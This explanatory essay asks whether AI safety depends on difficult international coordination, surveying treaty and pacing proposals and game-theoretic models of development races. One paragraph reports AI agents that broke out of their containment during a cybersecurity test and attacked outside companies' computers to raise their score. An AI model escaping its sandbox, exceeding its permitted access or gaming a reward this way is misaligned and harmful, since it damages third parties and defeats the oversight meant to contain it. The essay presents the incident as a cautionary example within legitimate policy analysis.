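# Does AI safety require very difficult global coordination?

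## The claim and the argument behind it

Frontier developers are the companies and state projects that train some of the world's most capable AI systems. Many researchers, including many of the developers' own employees, think that such systems could cause a catastrophe. A common view is that the developers can avert it only by holding back together, since any one that held back alone would lose its place to a less careful rival. Most of the rivals are in the United States and China, whose governments do not trust each other, so people who hold this view usually add that holding back together is extremely difficult. Some think it is impossible. *Coordination by common knowledge*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a common objection to any ban on uncontrollable AI, which is that nobody can achieve or enforce the necessary global coordination, so artificial general intelligence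 (AI that performs at human level across all cognitive tasks) is inevitable.

Coordination means several parties limiting what they do because the others limit it too. They may do so by agreement, under a law, or because each expects it of the others.

### What could go wrong, and who is involved

The catastrophe people in this debate most often worry about is loss of control. Developers train AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line, so a system may end up misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that a misaligned superintelligence, an AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could permanently disempower humanity and plausibly kill everyone. They work at the Machine Intelligence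 Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. They also list two other risks: misuse, such as using AI to make biological weapons or mount large cyberattacks, and war, which could start if new capabilities weaken deterrence and give a state a reason to strike first. Their proposal focuses mainly on misalignment because they think humanity would probably survive misuse and war.

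A small loss of control has already happened. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that some of its agents had broken out of the closed system meant to contain them during a cybersecurity test, got online and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, Modal Labs or both to get a higher score. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), granted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but argued that equally misaligned and more capable agents could have done catastrophic damage. That is an extrapolation, but not a far-fetched one. Nobody knows how likely the worst outcomes are. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI comes to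 outperform humans at every task. Those are guesses by people who build the technology, and they mainly show that the worry is not fringe.

In December 2026, the leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which has absorbed the AI company xAI, compete with them. The Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba. The American and Chinese governments matter because they can regulate these companies, fund them, or build their own systems.

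### What coordination could consist of

Companies could coordinate modestly by testing models jointly, pooling resources and sharing information, including warnings about dangers. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that these measures could reduce catastrophic risk. *Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal, would require more coordination. Evaluators would test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain research and development, and the other developers would be notified and pause related work too. They would all analyse the danger and put precautions in place, and would resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds.

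Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. A pause is a temporary halt to training or developing more capable systems. One worry behind pacing is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their more capable successors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggests a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones.

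The most demanding form of coordination is a treaty. Scher and colleagues have drafted one under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in public use when they wrote, took about 4 × 10^24, so the ban would cover runs of a size developers had already completed. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a different approach in its scenario *AI 2040*. The United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040, while companies in several countries continue to build more capable systems slowly and in full view of one another.

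Anyone who calls coordination very hard should say which of these they mean. Sharing test results is different from inspecting a rival's data centres, so evidence that governments rarely manage such inspections does little to show whether they can share results.

### Two claims that people run together

The slogan "AI safety requires very difficult global coordination" combines the claim that avoiding catastrophe requires coordination with the claim that this coordination is very difficult. Neither claim implies the other. Coordination can be necessary but easy, as it is for drivers, who must all keep to the same side of the road. The world's governments would find it very hard to agree on a single common language, but they get by without one. So a long list of failed treaties supports only the claim that coordination is difficult.

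Coordination between countries also differs from coordination within one. A government can order all the companies in its country to take the same precautions, even if they do not trust each other or consent. (Companies that try to coordinate privately face a different obstacle. Felstead points out that fear of antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, may deter American developers from cooperating even where cooperation is plainly beneficial.) No such authority exists over states, so each must be willing to join and have some way to verify that the others comply.

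Amodei's first essay divides the work into three parts: Anthropic commits on its own to giving outside evaluators roughly the access employees have; companies in democratic countries then coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law requires it; and democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. CeSIA's *International Governance*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, gives the usual argument that domestic rules are not enough, which is that no country has a monopoly on AI development, the harms cross borders, and each country fears that strict rules would leave it behind. All three points are fair, but they show only that domestic rules leave a gap. Whether those rules could still be enough depends on how far behind the foreign developers are and how much time safety takes.

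### The argument, step by step

Spelled out, the argument is this:

1. Making an AI system safe has a cost in time, money or capability (the safety cost).
2. A developer that pays this cost falls behind rivals that do not.
3. One unsafe developer can harm everyone.
4. No single company or state can prevent this alone.
5. So many parties must agree to limit what they do.
6. Such agreement is very hard to reach and to keep.

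Step 5 is the claim that safety requires coordination, which is supposed to follow from the first four steps. Step 6 is a separate premise, that coordination would be very difficult. Either claim could be true without the other, so coordination might be necessary but fairly easy, or very hard but unnecessary.

If safety work were always in a company's commercial interest, no company would need a rival's promise before investing in it. Amodei thinks this is partly the case. He writes in his second essay that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, other companies soon take an interest in the practice, and he calls the resulting competition a "race to the top". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that the companies invest less in safety than their own interests justify. Both may be right about a good deal of safety work. But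 Amodei also writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. If that is accurate, safety does require some commercial sacrifice, and the argument depends only on this being true of the last and most important part of safety work.

Safety work need not put a developer behind its rivals if a law requires all of them to do it. Dave Karpf takes a view close to this in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He blames the present race on a handful of unregulated companies chasing market share and investors' money, and notes that regulation changes what markets reward. A careful developer could also slow down and stay ahead if its lead, measured in months of progress over its nearest rival, were large enough. Scher and colleagues put the American lead at around six months, which would be more than enough if safety took three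 months but far too little if it took ten years.

If one unsafe developer can harm everyone, AI safety is a weakest-link problem, where the outcome depends on the least careful participant, just as a dyke protects a town only as well as its lowest stretch does. A good defence would undermine this step. Amodei expects well-built AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious ones. If he is right, a few careful developers with strong systems could protect everyone else from a careless one, unless attack is much easier than defence.

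A state could prevent the harm alone if it controlled something that every developer needs, and advanced chips are the obvious candidate. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post on the AI Futures Project's proposal, points out that only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories can make them. But the companies it names include China's Huawei and SMIC, as well as Nvidia, Intel and Taiwan's TSMC. Neither the US nor China can cut off the whole supply by itself, though either could seriously hinder the other.

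Step 5 has a logical gap. If no single actor can prevent the harm, at least two must act, but not necessarily many. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, said in remarks collected by Mowshowitz that the United States and China seem to be all one would need to begin with. Scher and colleagues insist that a halt must eventually extend to every country, but they too expect a coalition led by those two to draw in nearly all the others, with benefits where possible and sanctions where necessary. Considerably fewer parties may therefore have to agree freely than have to comply. That matters for the last step, because two parties can bargain and watch each other far more easily than two hundred can.

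Agreement would also be easier if the parties had less to gain by cheating.

### Two games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two models of the situation. Axios, like many others, calls it a "classic prisoner's dilemma". In that game, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both do better if neither defects than if both do. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, gives an example with weapons in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Two countries each decide whether to arm. A country spends 1 unit to arm, and if its neighbour does not arm, it seizes 10 units from the neighbour. In each cell below, country A's result comes first.

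| | B does not arm | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not arm** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **A arms** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

If B stays unarmed, A gets 9 by arming and 0 by refraining. If B arms, A loses 1 by arming and 10 by refraining. So A arms either way, B reasons the same way, and both end up at −1 when they could have had 0. A promise not to arm does little in a single round, because each side would gain by breaking it even if it were sure the other would keep its word. A penalty for cheating helps, as does a long series of rounds in which a side that cheats suffers for it later.

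Now let the weapon be a germ. As soon as either country cultivates it, there is an even chance that it escapes and costs both of them 10 units. If it does not escape, the game goes on as before. The averages are:

| | B does not arm | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not arm** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A arms** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Grace worked out these numbers for a race to build AI, but they apply equally well to a germ. Arming alone now yields −1, because A loses 1 by arming and has equal chances of winning or losing 10. If B refrains, A does best to refrain. If B arms, A still does better to arm, at −6, than to stay unarmed, at −10. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to refrain if it expects the other to refrain, and arms only if it doesn't. Once both sides expect restraint, it holds without any penalty for arming. The hard part is giving each side that confidence in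 the other, and verification can provide most of it.

The chance of an escape decides which game the two countries are in. With Grace's other numbers unchanged, a chance below 45% leaves them in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 45% and 90% they are in an assurance game. Above 90%, neither should touch the germ whatever the other does, and they need no coordination at all, only accurate information. Grace compares that last situation to the way the whole world manages not to eat sand. (The percentages mean nothing for AI, since the payoffs are invented.)

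What developers say about their own position doesn't settle whether they face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. It described each company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. That description fits both games equally well, because in both tables the side that holds back alone gets the worst result, −10. The games differ in whether a developer would keep racing if it were sure that all the others had stopped. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within a single day in September 2026. This is only weak evidence that they would stop if the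 others did, because an endorsement commits a company to little, and one that meant to defect would have given it too.

### Three readings of the argument

Even if every step is true today, it might not be true in other circumstances. On the *inherent* reading, coordination is necessary and hard in any world where people can build dangerous AI, whoever they are and however they organise themselves. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a lone developer would have nobody to coordinate with. A defender has to add that such a valuable technology will always attract several developers, which is plausible but needs its own argument.

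The *structural* reading is that the steps hold because of present arrangements, such as the number of developers, their competition for capital, the lack of binding law and the rivalry between Washington and Beijing. New executives at the same companies would face the same pressures and behave much the same way, but new laws or a different market might free them from those pressures. Karpf gives a structural account of the race.

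On the *idiosyncratic* reading, the difficulty comes from particular people and accidents of history, such as a feud between two founders or a government that came to power at the wrong moment. Much of it would go away if different people were involved.

A rough test is to imagine changing one thing at a time (the executives, then the laws, then the number of developers) and to ask each time whether the step would still be true. The answer may differ between the two claims. Safety might require some coordination because of the nature of dangerous AI, while the difficulty of getting it might depend a lot on who is in charge this year.

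### The main positions

MIRI and the AI Futures Project consider international agreement essential or nearly so. Scher and colleagues write that a halt must extend to all countries. Eli Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says more cautiously that international coordination is "likely required".

Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. He also wants talks with China, but Lifland reads him as implying that a domestic slowdown, made possible by the American lead, would probably be enough.

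In *An easy coordination problem?*, Katja Grace (2026) doubts that coordination must be very difficult. She asks what prevents a few very powerful executives, who call AI a huge danger, from arranging a mutual pause.

Others doubt the danger, or think that ordinary engineering will deal with it at little cost. Semafor reported that accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, dismissed the AI Futures Project's plan because they reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Hardly anyone's argument requires that destruction to be inevitable, however. Scher and colleagues rest their case for a treaty on a 10% chance of it.

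## How rivalry lowers spending on safety

Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of races between developers to work out how much safety developers would choose when it slows them down. The results depend a lot on the assumptions, and range from a race that continues until disaster strikes to complete safety without any agreement.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and much-cited model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, so each increase in safety lowers its score by the same amount, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI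 works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the other teams took.

A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e measures enmity, from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that n teams must choose their safety levels before anyone knows how capable any team is, including their own. (Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when developers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.) The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices such that no team could do better by changing only its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, rather than losing to an equally safe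 rival, is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ / (e × n)

If μ is at least e × n, every team chooses total safety and nobody needs an agreement.

If two teams race with e and μ both equal to 1, and both choose total safety, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. But either team could raise its chance of winning to two thirds, and its expected payoff to 0.54, by lowering its safety to about 0.82. The other team's best reply is to go down to 0.70, the first team's best reply to that is 0.62, and so on until both reach 0.5. Each team still wins half the time, but half of all races now end in disaster, so each team's expected payoff is only 0.25. If only one team went back to total safety, its expected payoff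 would fall to 0.125.

This resembles a prisoner's dilemma, except that the teams still spend something on safety, because a team gains very little by winning with a dangerous AI.

### Numbers, enmity and information

Armstrong and colleagues also find that a team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is. When capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins. To overtake it, the second team would have to choose a safety level lower than the leader's by the full lead. That isn't worthwhile if the leader's safety is no higher than the lead divided by e, so the leader chooses exactly that level, or total safety if the lead is larger than e.

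Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **Two teams, e = 1, μ = 4** | 0% | 8% | 23% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability. At e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk is then 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and a weak team rarely beats four others. Less enmity always makes the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capability, including their own. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason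 to cut corners. This result depends partly on the rule that the highest score wins however small the margin. If a narrow lead were worth less, close rivals would gain less by cutting corners.

The last row matters most for applying the model to real developers. μ measures how much differences in skill matter relative to the speed a team gains by dropping every precaution. Raising it from 1 to 4 cuts the risk from 67% to 23% when capabilities are public, and to zero when nobody knows them. The model shows how rivalry could lower safety, but we can't use it to estimate the size of the effect because no one has measured μ or e for Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek.

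Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about numbers by another route. Their firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and with more firms in the race, each puts a larger share into speed. They also find that giving every firm more resources always brings powerful AI sooner, but makes it safer if there are few firms and more dangerous if there are many. Restricting computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with only a few developers. (The dividing line is the number of firms at which winning the race stops being worth anything on average, though they go on racing beyond it.)

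### What could raise safety without a pact

Dziuda and her colleagues also found that one firm can slow the others by credibly committing itself to caution (UChicago News, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*). The same is true in the two-team example. If one team commits to total safety and the other knows it, the other does best with a safety level of 0.82, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 12%. The committed team expects 0.33, which is less than its rival's 0.54 but more than the 0.25 it would have had in the race. So in this example a team gains by committing even if no other team promises anything.

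The commitment is hard to make binding. Once the rival has settled on 0.82, the committed team would do better to drop to 0.70, and the rival knows this. A safety policy that a company can rewrite is not binding in the way the example requires.

Liability is another possible remedy, which Armstrong and colleagues left out of their model. Suppose that a team whose AI causes a disaster loses an extra amount, L, measured in units of the prize. In the example where neither team knows any capability, each then chooses s = 1/2 + L/(1 + L), which reaches total safety when L is 1. A fine as large as the prize would therefore be enough. But the prize is the value of winning a race to powerful AI, which may be worth far more than everything the company owns, and no court could collect a fine after human extinction. Liability therefore gives companies a good reason to prevent accidents of the size that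 courts already deal with, but does much less to prevent the disasters that people in this debate fear most.

Within one country, a law that requires precautions in advance avoids this problem. Both teams in the example would also be better off under such a law, since each expects 0.5 when both must choose total safety and 0.25 when they are free to race. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that companies' calls for regulation may be partly self-interested, because common rules relieve the pressure on each company to sacrifice safety.

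The most doubtful assumption is that every bit of safety slows a team down, since some safety work makes up for the time it takes. Suppose that in the two-team example only safety above 0.5 slows a team down. The teams still end up at 0.5, and half the races still end in disaster, because they would have accepted a slowdown to reach that level anyway. If only safety above 0.8 slows them down, they end up at 0.8 and the risk falls to 20%. So safety work that doesn't slow developers down lowers the risk only if it covers more of the danger than competing developers would have dealt with even if it slowed them down.

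### Rivals who can wait

In all these races, someone builds the AI, however unsafe it is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets the rivals wait. Two states compete to be the first to deploy a powerful technology. There are three levels of knowledge about the technology, and each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. A state at the top level can use the technology with no risk of disaster. A state below that level can wait or deploy the strongest version it knows how to build, and at the middle level it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster gives both states a payoff of −1. Losing the race gives a payoff of −e, where e is less than 1, and winning gives 0.

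If both states are at the middle level and both wait, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects to lose e/2. If one of them instead deploys the weaker version, it ends the race at once with probability q, either by winning or by causing a disaster. The probability of a disaster alone is d. Deploying therefore avoids the expected loss of e/2 with probability q, but adds the risk d. Both states can wait without an agreement as long as d is at least q × e/2.

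If e is 0.3 and q is 0.5, neither state gains by deploying the weaker version when its risk of disaster is 7.5% or more. Suppose that risk is 8% and the strongest version is far too dangerous to use. Both states can wait until one of them has mastered the technology, and there is no disaster. But if safety researchers lower the risk to 5%, each state does better to deploy at once. If each has a one in four chance of moving up in a period, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from zero to about 9%.

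Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. In one of their examples, the states always deploy the strongest version they have if its risk of disaster is below about 17%, and never do so before mastering the technology if the risk is above about 20%. Safety research does not always backfire like this. If the states would deploy the strongest version anyway, which is more likely when enmity is high, making it safer reduces the risk. For some parameter values the model has several equilibria, and Stafford and colleagues concentrate on the least dangerous one, so they show only that rivals can wait under these conditions, not that they will.

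Stafford and colleagues also ask whether a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader. If enmity is moderate, or the state that is behind has little chance of winning with its current technology, that state waits, and the risk rises if it catches up. If enmity is high and its technology gives it a real chance, it gambles, and the risk falls if it catches up. They compare this to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level have little reason to cheat, and those far behind have given up, but one who is only moderately far behind may be able to win by cutting a corner. So a careful leader can't assume that a bigger lead makes everyone safer, because it might make a rival desperate rather than push it out of the race.

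A leader might also offer its rival something in return for restraint. In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries with it. This requires coordination, but of a fairly easy kind, since sometimes neither state would gain by breaking the pact.

### Rivals who can watch each other

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Hassabis said he thought so. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why such an agreement should be hard to get.

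In one model, two firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot start again. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is advancing, there is some risk of a disaster that ends all profits for both. Once one firm has stopped, the other gains by continuing as long as the percentage growth in its profits exceeds the chance of disaster over the same period, and it stops when the risk becomes larger.

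If each firm can see at once when the other stops, neither goes past this point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this, have nobody left to race, and stop too. So the firms don't need an agreement, as long as each can see what the other is doing and knows that the other is rational.

Fudenberg and Koh show that rivals may stop without an agreement, but not that they will stop in time. A firm whose profits doubled with every year of progress would keep going until the chance of disaster reached 50% a year. The firms care only about their own profits, so they accept risks that nobody else would accept.

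A firm has less reason to stop racing if its rival will be slow to learn that it has stopped. The firm that stops first falls behind, and the danger continues until the rival finds out. If the delay is long enough, it is an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, the discount rate is 10% and the risk of disaster is 63% a year, if we treat the model's units of time as years. Racing forever is then an equilibrium only if the news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. This suggests that two rational firms have little need for inspectors when the danger is that large and each is certain the other is rational.

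The firms need them more if either suspects that the other will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm has some probability, known to both, of being "crazy", meaning that it races whatever happens. In the same example, with news taking two years on average, neither firm ever stops if the chance that its rival is rational is below about 9%. Between 9% and 17%, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria. Above 17%, a firm does better to stop first than to race forever. If the chance is 50%, two rational firms race forever at most 4% of the time. These thresholds are low because the assumed danger is so high. If the risk were 45% a year, a firm would stop first only if it thought the chance that its rival was rational was at least 38%.

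Better monitoring does not always help. A firm that stops first loses less, because its rival responds sooner. But a firm also loses less by racing until its rival has definitely stopped, and if both firms do that, neither stops. In the example, if the chance that a rival is rational is about 8%, the firms can stop together when news takes longer than about 2.3 years on average. They cannot when it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, but below seven months they have a reason to stop again. Clark, in the newsletter *Import AI 468*, took the paper as a case for sharing and checking information about AI development, much as in nuclear arms control. That is right if the checks are fast or the firms already trust each other a lot, but a slow and partial system between deeply suspicious rivals could do harm.

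The model also treats AI as dangerous only while someone is developing it, but misaligned systems already in use would remain dangerous after development stops. Fudenberg and Koh note that if the danger persists, firms slow down in response to how fast the risk is growing rather than how large it is. Firms that already face a severe risk have less to lose by adding to it.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

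The same economists, Fudenberg and Koh, built a second model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a response to Amodei's call for pacing. In the model, each of two firms chooses its speed at every moment, and safety research advances at a fixed fraction, g, of the firms' top speed. Disaster is possible whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, and only then. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, β.

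The result depends on the hazard, which is the rate at which disaster threatens while the firms race:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot keep up joint pacing.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not.

Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, two firms that start level each get 0.40 per unit of current profit if both pace, and 0.34 if both race. But if its rival keeps racing, a firm that is slightly ahead gets 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing. This is an assurance game, like the one with the germ in the previous section.

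If safety research moved at 90% of top speed, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium at the same hazard. Faster safety research helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model because a firm then gains little by moving faster than the research does. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, it can do harm, because a state may be tempted to deploy something it would otherwise have left alone. Which effect is stronger in practice probably depends on whether the research lets developers keep pace with the danger or only makes a reckless step look safer. Neither model can show which is stronger. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety research advances at a fixed rate, so their firms choose how fast to go but not how much to spend on safety.

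Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. A company may use an AI model internally for months before rivals learn what it can do. If the hazard stays constant at 0.9, companies can sustain pacing only if this lag is below about 0.6 units of time in the example. A company that raced in secret for that long would gain a lasting lead and earn profits 36% higher than in an even race. With any lag, however short, racing together is also an equilibrium, so transparency makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, like those Amodei has promised to admit at Anthropic, could shorten the lag.

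This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams are safest when they know nothing about each other, because the two models are about different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable a rival is, choose a safety level once and cannot react afterwards. Fudenberg and Koh's firms see what a rival is doing and can respond, so each knows that cheating will start a race. Companies that want to pace should therefore care more about proving that they have slowed down than about publishing how capable they are, though in practice it may be difficult to do one without the other.

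### A race in the laboratory

All these models assume that the rivals calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people behave. They recruited 338 people online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In every round each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately, with 2.4 units against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, or the two split the prize if they tied.

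A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. For a player who had chosen it in every round, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum setback risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people who disliked risk would choose it less often than others. Neither prediction came true. The prize may explain why the higher maximum did not make players more cautious. In a nine-round game, a player who chose Unsafe just once against a rival who always chose Safe would win all 100 units, with a setback risk of only 10% even in the most dangerous group.

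The rival's last move mattered more. Among players who were level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe fell by about a quarter for each step they were ahead, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again if they were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for all these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on these findings.

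Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population whose members copy whichever strategies earn most. With a maximum risk of 10%, always choosing Unsafe did best. At 60%, the best strategy was to open with Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. At 90%, it was to open with Safe and then copy. So a large enough risk to themselves can lead rivals to play mostly safe without any agreement. But these results assume that members respond strongly to differences in earnings. To match what the real players did, the researchers had to make the responses much weaker and add more random switching.

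The players were ordinary people, 44% of them from South Africa, not executives with billions of dollars at stake. The larger difference from the real race is that a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so a careful player was safe from a rival's recklessness.

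## When racing is against the racer's own interest

A large enough shared danger turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, as in the example of the germ, but many people still think AI developers are stuck in a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for this view in 2024. He called a safety treaty fanciful, arguing that any government that took AI seriously would realise that a few months' delay could leave it behind for good, and would be too tempted to break out of the treaty. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his argument to dispute it.

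### Racing without a reason to race

In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Katja Grace distinguishes people going as fast as they can from incentives that reward going fast, since the word "race" can mean either. If a group of chess champions play chess when all the prizes are for checkers, they aren't in a chess tournament, and any who hope to win a prize by playing chess are making a mistake. Companies could likewise be building AI as fast as possible even if doing so isn't in their interest.

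Grace insists on this because people use the race to justify imposing great risks on others and giving up on persuading rivals to slow down. Both justifications depend on the incentives being those of a race, and the fact that everyone is hurrying doesn't show that they are.

In the Trojan horse comparison, several cities are each racing to haul a huge wooden horse through their gates before their enemies can get one. The horses may contain treasure or enemy soldiers. The fact that other cities are doing this does not by itself give a citizen a reason to want the biggest horse in their own town square.

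The Trojan horse comparison overstates how much caution protects a developer. Soldiers hidden in a horse sack the city that let them in, so a city that leaves its horse outside avoids that danger, but a misaligned superintelligence would threaten careful and careless developers alike. Grace's earlier essay for TIME, *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023), captures this shared risk by describing a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. They can all get there by stepping carefully, but anyone who sprints may break the ice under everyone. Grace also pointed out that one side can always win a classic arms race, at least in theory, while an AI race may end with the AI winning instead of any side.

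Whether it makes sense for a developer to race to build advanced AI depends on how likely one racing developer is to cause a catastrophe, how much a second adds to that risk, and how much the developer minds someone else getting the benefits first.

### Three games with the same moves

A simple illustration, with invented numbers, puts these quantities together. Two developers each choose to race or hold back. For each of them, winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe victory is worth *a*. If *a* is 0.2, losing to the rival is nearly as bad as a disaster. If *a* is 0.8, it is nearly as good as winning. When both hold back, there is no disaster and each is equally likely to come first. When only one races, it wins unless there is a disaster, which has probability *q*. When both race, their chances are equal again, but a disaster has probability *p*. A developer's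 average payoffs are:

- (1 + *a*)/2 if both hold back
- 1 − *q* if it races alone
- (1 − *q*)*a* if it holds back and its rival races
- (1 − *p*)(1 + *a*)/2 if both race

| | *a* = 0.2, *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.1 | *a* = 0.2, *p* = 0.6, *q* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.8, *p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both hold back** | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| **It races alone** | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| **Only its rival races** | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
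| **Both race** | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| **Type of game** | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Restraint is always better |

With risks of 10% and 20%, a developer does better to race whatever its rival does. Racing gets it 0.90 rather than 0.60 if the rival holds back, and 0.48 rather than 0.18 if the rival races. With risks of 50% and 60%, racing is still better if the rival races (0.24 rather than 0.10), but holding back is better if the rival holds back. When *a* is 0.8, *p* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.3, the developer should hold back whatever its rival does.

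Those last risks are lower than the ones in the assurance game, but restraint is still more attractive, partly because losing matters less and partly because a second racer adds 20 percentage points to the danger rather than 10. In general, racing against a cautious rival is in a developer's interest only if *q* is below (1 − *a*)/2. Joining a rival that is already racing is in its interest only if (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) is above 2*a*/(1 + *a*). If *a* is 0.2, joining is a mistake only if it cuts the chance of survival by more than two thirds, but if *a* is 0.8, a cut of more than one ninth is enough. So a developer with a racing rival needs to know how much danger it would add by joining, which may be small even when the race is already very dangerous.

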